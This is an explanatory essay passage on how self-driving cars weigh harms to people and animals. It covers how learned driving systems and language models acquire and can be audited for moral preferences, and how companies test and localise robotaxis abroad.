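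The recall shows that a working robotaxi system assigned damage scores to the objects it detected, and that a wrong score could help cause a collision. The company presumably never decided that hitting poles was acceptable, but an observer who knew only that the car had driven into one could easily have thought it had.

Errors about animals would be harder to recognise. Suppose a country sets *w* at 12, so that its cars should hit the parked car rather than the dog. One car's software estimates a 60% probability that the shape ahead is a dog; otherwise, it may be a plastic bag. The software multiplies 12 by 0.6, gets 7.2 and brakes, as it would for a certain dog if the country had set *w* at 7.2. If engineers had trained the software on streets with few stray dogs, it might recognise strays with less confidence than pets on leads. The car's treatment of strays would then look like contempt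 from a foreign company, even though the company had used the local value.

A small doubt in the other direction matters even more. Suppose the car is 99% sure that it sees a dog but leaves a 1% chance that it is a crouching child, whom a collision would seriously injure. This adds 0.6 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 6 units, to the cost of braking, but only 0.5 to the cost of hitting the parked car:

$$\text{Brake: } 0.594w+7 \qquad \text{Hit the parked car: } 0.0495w+7$$

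Hitting the parked car now has the lower total expected harm for any value of *w* above zero. A strict human-first order gives the same answer, because expected human harm is 7 for braking and 2 for hitting the parked car. People who disagree completely about how much a dog matters should therefore want the car to make the same choice. But a planner that keeps only the most likely label, "dog", discards the 1% chance of a child and goes back to braking whenever *w* is below 10.

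## Testing which values a finished system shows, at home and in another country

Engineers who give a dog a weight of 12 can look the number up later. A driving system that learned from recordings may contain no such number. Some developers now use language models, which are networks trained to produce text, to reason about traffic, and these don't contain such numbers either. Either kind of system can still consistently favor some road objects over others, but a tester has to watch its choices to find out which ones.

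### How a ranking forms without anyone writing it

In the simplest kind of imitation learning, engineers show a network recorded scenes and adjust it until its driving resembles the human driver's:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert a_n-\pi_\theta(s_n)\rVert^2$$

Here *s<sub>n</sub>* is a recorded scene, *a<sub>n</sub>* is what the driver did, *π<sub>θ</sub>*(*s<sub>n</sub>*) is what the network would do, and *θ* stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The formula has no term for dogs or parked cars, but if the drivers usually braked for dogs and rarely for pigeons, the network makes smaller errors by doing the same.

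The network can also exaggerate a habit. Suppose three out of four drivers go 40 km/h past a person waiting at a crossing, and the fourth stops. The formula steers the network towards the average, 30 km/h, a speed none of them chose. Engineers can avoid this by making the network choose between distinct actions. But if it always picks the most common action, it will drive past everybody, although a quarter of the drivers stopped.

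In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI team, describes a judgement he thinks rules handle badly. A car could avoid a large puddle by entering the oncoming lane, but whether it should depends on whether anything is coming and how far ahead the car can see. He calls this a "tiny trolley problem". According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he has also written that robots that learn from human driving pick up values "aligned with what humans value."

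That is too optimistic, because people often drive in ways they would not defend. Most Japanese drivers used to ignore people waiting at crossings, and some Australians admitted deliberately driving close to cyclists. Elluswamy also shows a Tesla waiting for a line of chickens to cross, including a straggler. The clip is good evidence that the software detects chickens. But waiting on a quiet road takes only a few seconds, so the clip doesn't show what the car would do if avoiding them required more than a short wait.

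The recordings aren't a neutral sample of human driving either. Elluswamy says Tesla's fleet could produce 500 years of driving data every day, most of it boring, so the company collects only the interesting parts. If its engineers look for clips of drivers braking skilfully for dogs, the car may learn to treat dogs better than the average driver does, but it may learn nothing useful about hedgehogs if nobody looks for clips of them.

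Training a language model for an unrelated purpose can change its answers about driving. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) used economic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma to train one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to pursue its own interest and another to follow a Kantian rule of acting as everyone should. Both versions then answered that a self-driving car should save more lives. But when family members were at risk, the self-interested version became less willing to buy such a car, while the Kantian version's answers stayed the same. The original model consistently put other people before itself. A company that retrained a model to negotiate prices could therefore unintentionally change the model's answers about cars.

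### Inferring a weight from a car's choices

A tester can vary one feature of a scenario at a time, as the Moral Machine did with its visitors, and see how the software's response changes. If the car brakes for a dog but not for a cat of the same size, in the same place and at the same speed, then some other difference between the two animals explains the response.

A single choice reveals very little about a weight, but a series can narrow it down. In the street scene, the car switches from braking to hitting the parked car when the dog's weight *w* passes 10, assuming that the damage costs 5 units. With damage of *D* units, the switch comes at

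$$0.6w+1=0.05w+D+1.5\quad\Rightarrow\quad w=\frac{D+0.5}{0.55}$$

The tester can use this in reverse by parking more and more expensive cars at the kerb. If the self-driving car hits the parked car when the damage would be 5 units but brakes when it would be 8, the weight it gives the dog is between 10 and about 15.5.

This works only if the tester and the software use the same probabilities. Suppose the software's weight for the dog is 20, but it estimates a 30% chance that braking will kill the dog when the true chance is 60%. It will then brake rather than hit the parked car once the damage to the car exceeds 4.5 units, and a tester who assumes 60% will conclude that the weight is about 9, roughly half its true value.

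A learned system may not weigh a dog against property consistently. If it hits a $4,000 car to save a dog, hits the dog to spare a $6,000 car, and hits an $8,000 car to save the dog, no single dollar value for the dog fits all three choices. The tester should report that inconsistency, because an average would hide it.

### Language models in the Moral Machine

Language models are easy to test this way because they can answer thousands of written dilemmas. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) reports the largest such test so far, covering 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Most judged 10,000 Moral Machine scenarios that varied the original nine factors, while slower models that reason at length before answering judged 5,000.

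Takemoto calculated each model's average marginal component effects (AMCEs) and compared them with the worldwide human averages:

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}(m_k-h_k)^2}$$

Here *m<sub>k</sub>* is the model's effect for factor *k* and *h<sub>k</sub>* is the human one. Larger models were closer to the human averages, with *D* roughly proportional to size to the power of −0.10. *D* was therefore about 21% smaller for a model ten times as large, and halving it would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size explained about half of the variation. Models that reasoned at length were also closer, especially the smaller ones, but newer models were no closer than older ones once he allowed for size and reasoning.

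These results show that a preference pattern can emerge without anyone programming it, but a model whose preferences are close to the human averages isn't necessarily suitable for a car. Those averages favor high-status people, so a model that ignored status, as German and EU rules require of driverless cars, would be further from them. The averages also come mostly from Western respondents, as Takemoto acknowledges, and a model that matched them perfectly might not match any individual country.

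The same problem appears in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024), which tested 19 models on six of the factors. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was the furthest from human preferences, partly because it always saved people rather than pets, as the German ethics commission's rule 7 would require.

Some models also rank lives in ways that hardly anyone would defend. *Value Laden* (2025), a post on Punya Mishra's blog, describes research in which models valued lives differently depending on the person's country, sometimes favouring Japanese or African lives over American ones. The pattern was more consistent in larger models. Increasing a model's size may therefore bring its answers closer to the average person's on some questions but make it show odd preferences more consistently on others.

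### Whether models follow national preferences

In a June 2026 audit, Ng and Kasneci tested whether a model's preferences differ between countries in the way people's do. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite nine scenarios in which a robot must decide whom to help first. In one, a hotel robot can evacuate either three wheelchair users or one, and in another, a therapy robot chooses between a chief executive and a homeless patient. They used English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. With four styles of instruction and 100 repetitions of each prompt, they collected 57,600 decisions.

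They compared the order of the four countries in the models' answers with their order in the Moral Machine's rescaled scores, using Kendall's *τ*:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}-\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Four countries make six pairs. People in the United States have the strongest preference for saving the larger group, followed by people in Mexico, China and Japan. A model that chose the larger group 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time in those countries, respectively, would score 1. A model that always chose the larger group would score 0, because every pair would be tied.

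Across all the tests, *τ* was only 0.086, so the models hardly followed the national differences. Mistral Large did best, with 0.315. In nearly half of the results on group size, the models gave identical answers for all four countries. Telling a model which country it was in and asking it to reason step by step could weaken the match with those differences. Only adding examples of local tendencies consistently improved it, but Ng and Kasneci based those examples on the same national scores they were testing against, so the models had partly been given the answers.

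Ng and Kasneci report that the models were well calibrated about 31% of the time in English and 32% in Spanish, but only 19% in Chinese and 17% in Japanese. A model counted as well calibrated only if it got a country's position roughly right and also favoured the larger, younger or higher-status side. In many Chinese and Japanese cases, the model correctly showed a weaker preference but went too far and favoured the other side. If those cases are included, Japan comes first with 44% and China last with 37%, so the gap between Western and Asian languages largely disappears. The models' mistakes still differed by language, but the models didn't miss Asian preferences entirely.

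Following the national scores isn't always desirable. A robot that helped the executive before the homeless patient more often in Mexico than in Japan would do well on this measure, while one that always evacuated the larger group would do badly, even though people in all four countries tend to prefer saving more lives. Ng and Kasneci present the scores as a description of people's preferences, not as a standard of right conduct, and recommend using such audits alongside limits based on rights.

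### Whether the language of the question matters

Jin and colleagues translated 460 dilemmas into 107 languages and presented each in both orders, for a total of 98,440 questions. Most models' preferences varied noticeably with the language. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave animals more weight in one group of languages, which included Georgian and Filipino, than in the rest, where it always saved the humans. Nothing suggests that Georgians and Filipinos themselves give animals unusual weight. Models did about as well in languages with few speakers as in widely spoken ones.

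Some of this variation may come from wording. When Jin and colleagues paraphrased the dilemmas five ways for two Llama models, at least four of the five answers agreed in only 76% of cases. Google had also translated the dilemmas by machine, so a clumsy phrase in one language could look like a moral difference.

The language in which a model reasons can affect its moral verdicts more than the language of the question does. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave models everyday dilemmas in English or Chinese and told them to reason in either language. Across the nine models that managed every combination, changing the language of the question shifted the rate of condemning verdicts by 3.5 percentage points on average, while changing the language of reasoning shifted it by 7.2. A carmaker that tested a model reasoning in English could therefore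 get different results if a local team later told the model to reason in Chinese.

But switching a model to another language doesn't give it the values of that language's speakers. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compares 13 models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models' judgements differed between languages but usually matched human judgements best in English, even those of Chinese speakers. Utilitarian reasoning dominated in five of the six languages, and the values the models expressed had little consistent connection with those of the local population.

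A model isn't a reliable substitute for a local survey either. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) asked 45 models to predict how groups of people answered questions from 20 datasets, including the Moral Machine. A perfect prediction scored 100, and assuming that people chose every option equally often scored 0. The best model scored 40.8. If 80% of a group chose one of two options, a score of about 40 would correspond to a prediction of 62%. Newer models may do better, but a company that wants to know what people in Jakarta think about dogs should survey them.

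### Why an answer in text may not predict driving

Many models refuse to choose between human lives, so testers often have to push them to answer. Jin and colleagues did this by ending each question with an unfinished sentence about whom the car should save. The forced answer may reveal a preference, or it may be close to random. The team also found that models reacted to the word "swerving", so it listed the two groups without saying which would require a swerve. This made the comparison cleaner, but the dilemma no longer included a driving decision.

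A car's planner works from uncertain sensor readings, not from a sentence telling it that a boy and an old man are ahead and one of them will die. Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* argues that an automated vehicle probably uses something like a partially observed Markov decision process. In this kind of model, the system never knows the exact state of the world. It assigns probabilities to the possible states, chooses an action, and updates the probabilities when it receives new sensor readings. Someone still has to decide which outcomes the system values, and Brookings wants companies to make those choices transparent.

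Elluswamy says that Tesla's system can reason in words about a road closure, but that producing so much text while driving would take too long. Engineers can instead use the reasoning during training and then have the network drive without producing text. The model a tester questions may therefore differ from the network that drives the car.

None of these audits checked its results against how a moving car behaves. They are still useful when a language model helps to train or control a car. If the model favours executives over homeless people in its written answers, engineers should check that the car's driving doesn't show the same preference. But passing a text audit doesn't show that the car will leave enough room for a cyclist.

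### What companies change when they take cars abroad

Waymo's cars drove in Tokyo in 2025, their first tests outside the United States. They had to handle driving on the left and much narrower streets (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Aims to Launch in Tokyo in 2027*). In October 2026, Waymo (2026) and Toyota announced that they would start testing a fleet of Toyota bZ4X cars in Japan in 2027 and later send the model to Britain.

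In London, Waymo (2026) began with tests on a closed course. Local professionals then drove its cars for tens of thousands of miles, and the company used the recorded data to train its software in a simulated London. A company representative told City AM (*How do you teach a robotaxi London?*) that the cars' route no longer included a small street in Shoreditch where residents had complained about cars repeatedly reversing at night. The representative explained that Waymo now had enough data from the area, so it is unclear whether the complaints influenced the decision.

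Uber and the British company Wayve opened London's first robotaxi service in September 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). The service started with a person behind the wheel because the companies still needed approval to run without one. Anyone studying how those cars treated cyclists would have had to separate what the software did from what that person did.

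These preparations involve four kinds of local difference, and each calls for different evidence:

| Local difference | Example | What a company needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic law | Which side to drive on, when a bus lane is open | The law and the signs |
| Road custom | What flashing headlights mean | How local people drive |
| Unfamiliar objects | A kangaroo, or a cow lying in the road | What they look like and how they move |
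| Moral priorities | How much damage to accept to save a dog | Public decisions, ethical argument and surveys |

Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that Chinese rules stopped Tesla from taking its recordings out of the country, and American rules stopped it from training its software in China. Tesla therefore used videos of Chinese streets from the internet. Musk said bus lanes, which are open to cars only at certain hours, were one of the biggest challenges. A network may learn from online videos what a bus lane looks like, but people tend to post crashes and near misses, so the videos are a poor guide to how Chinese drivers normally treat pedestrians.

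A driving system can respond badly to unfamiliar objects even if it isn't designed to give them less weight. In 2017 Volvo said that its animal detection system, developed with moose in Sweden, was failing with kangaroos. The system judged an animal's distance from its position relative to the ground, so a kangaroo in mid-hop seemed further away than it was. A system trained only on fenced cattle may wait for a cow lying in an Indian street to move, while local drivers go round her. Engineers can train the car to go round her without deciding whether she is sacred.

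India may not provide much evidence soon. Its transport minister said in 2023 that he would not allow driverless cars because drivers would lose their jobs. Companies have moved faster in the Gulf, where Uber and the Chinese firm WeRide started a driverless service in Abu Dhabi in November 2025.

Companies say much less about moral priorities than about roads. Waymo tells Londoners that its system is trained to anticipate what pedestrians, cyclists and cars will do, but a car can predict a cyclist's movements correctly and still pass too close to her. Neither Waymo nor Wayve appears to have published how much damage it would accept to keep its cars from hitting an animal, or whether the answer is the same in London as elsewhere. Waymo's policy on chipmunks and birds, which came out in an interview, is a rare exception.

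### A test before the car goes on sale

A regulator could test for these priorities without seeing the company's code:

1. Fix a scene, including the road, weather, speeds and everyone's starting position.
2. Put an adult in the car's path. Then run the same scene with a child, a dog, a cat, a cow and an empty box.
3. Record the car's path and speed, when it first reacted, and how close it came to everyone else.
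4. Remove one way out, such as the parked car, and repeat the whole series.
5. Repeat everything with the settings meant for the other country.
6. List every scene in which the choice changes, and find out why.

If the system has no adjustable weights, the fifth step compares the version trained at home with the one trained on local recordings.

As an illustration, suppose a company's home settings give a dog a weight of 8 and a cat 4, and its foreign settings give them 20 and 8. Suppose also that one collision in ten with a cow seriously injures someone in the car. With the other numbers from the street scene, the results would be:

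| In the car's path | Street with a parked car | Street without a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Child | Hits the parked car in both countries | Swerves towards the cyclist in both |
| Dog | Brakes at home, hits the parked car abroad | Brakes at home, swerves towards the cyclist abroad |
| Cat | Brakes in both countries | Brakes in both |
| Cow | Hits the parked car in both countries | Swerves towards the cyclist in both |

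The cat's weight has doubled, but the car's behavior hasn't changed. The car treats the cow like the child because of the danger to the people inside, so the cow's row isn't evidence of reverence for cows. Only the fourth step reveals that the car's choice about the dog changes on both streets. The release should wait until somebody has agreed to the change that endangers the cyclist.

Simulators make such tests affordable. Waymo (2026) has presented one that can generate encounters with a Texas longhorn, a lion or an elephant. Engineers can change the layout of a scene by hand or describe the change in words, and see what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Tesla's simulator can replay an old incident with newer software. In Elluswamy's example, a Tesla drove too close to a pedestrian walking a dog, and the newer version keeps further away. The reconstruction left out a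 stop sign, an omission he considers unimportant in that case. In a test of priorities, a missing sign could change who has the right of way, so testers should check the simulated scenes and repeat some of them on a track with dummies.

A single run isn't enough either. Suppose the car detects adults in time in 95% of runs and children in 90%. With 100 runs for each group, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about 3.7 percentage points, so the five-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 runs for each, the standard error falls to about 1.2 points, and chance is a very unlikely explanation.

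### Signs that something is wrong

Unequal detection is the most serious failure to test for, because a car can't protect someone it hasn't detected. The philosopher Peter Singer told Berk that biased training data and the way cameras work make some systems less reliable at detecting dark-skinned pedestrians. Researchers at King's College London tested eight pedestrian detectors in 2023 and found that they missed children much more often than adults. The gap between skin colours was smaller. These were research systems rather than any company's product, and a car with radar or lidar might do better. A regulator should still compare how far away a car first reacts to people of different ages, sizes and skin colours, including people in wheelchairs, by day and at night.

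Testers need to make the same comparison with animals, using dark and pale coats, and strays as well as pets on leads. They should also include an animal that disappears from view, as KitKat did under the bumper. If a car responds worse to a black dog than to a white one at night but equally well to both at noon, the problem is probably detection. If it detects both dogs equally early but brakes only for the white one, engineers have to look at what it learned to do after detection.

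Testers should measure the car's speed and the gap it leaves each time it passes a cyclist. Britain's Highway Code advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 mph, while German law requires 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres outside them. A car might respect these limits on average but give some riders less room than others. In 2006 the psychologist Ian Walker cycled around two English cities with a distance sensor and found that drivers passed him about 8.5 centimetres closer when he wore a helmet. Other researchers have disputed the result, but testers can easily check a car for the same effect by changing only the rider's helmet and clothes and comparing the gaps.

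A company should also look for situations where a local version of the system is worse for people even though nobody decided it should be. If a car leaves cyclists 1.6 metres of space in one city and 1.2 metres in another, on equally wide roads, it may have learned a bad habit from recordings of local driving. The company would need evidence that cyclists there had accepted the smaller gap before calling it a cultural preference.

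Complaints can show where to test. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation of hundreds of reported incidents, including failures to yield to pedestrians and close calls with cyclists and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. But neither a list of complaints nor a total number of rides shows whether wheelchair users have more close calls than other people. To find out, a regulator needs records of near misses and of how often the cars meet each group. Lawmakers in Arizona proposed making companies report near misses, but the bill failed.
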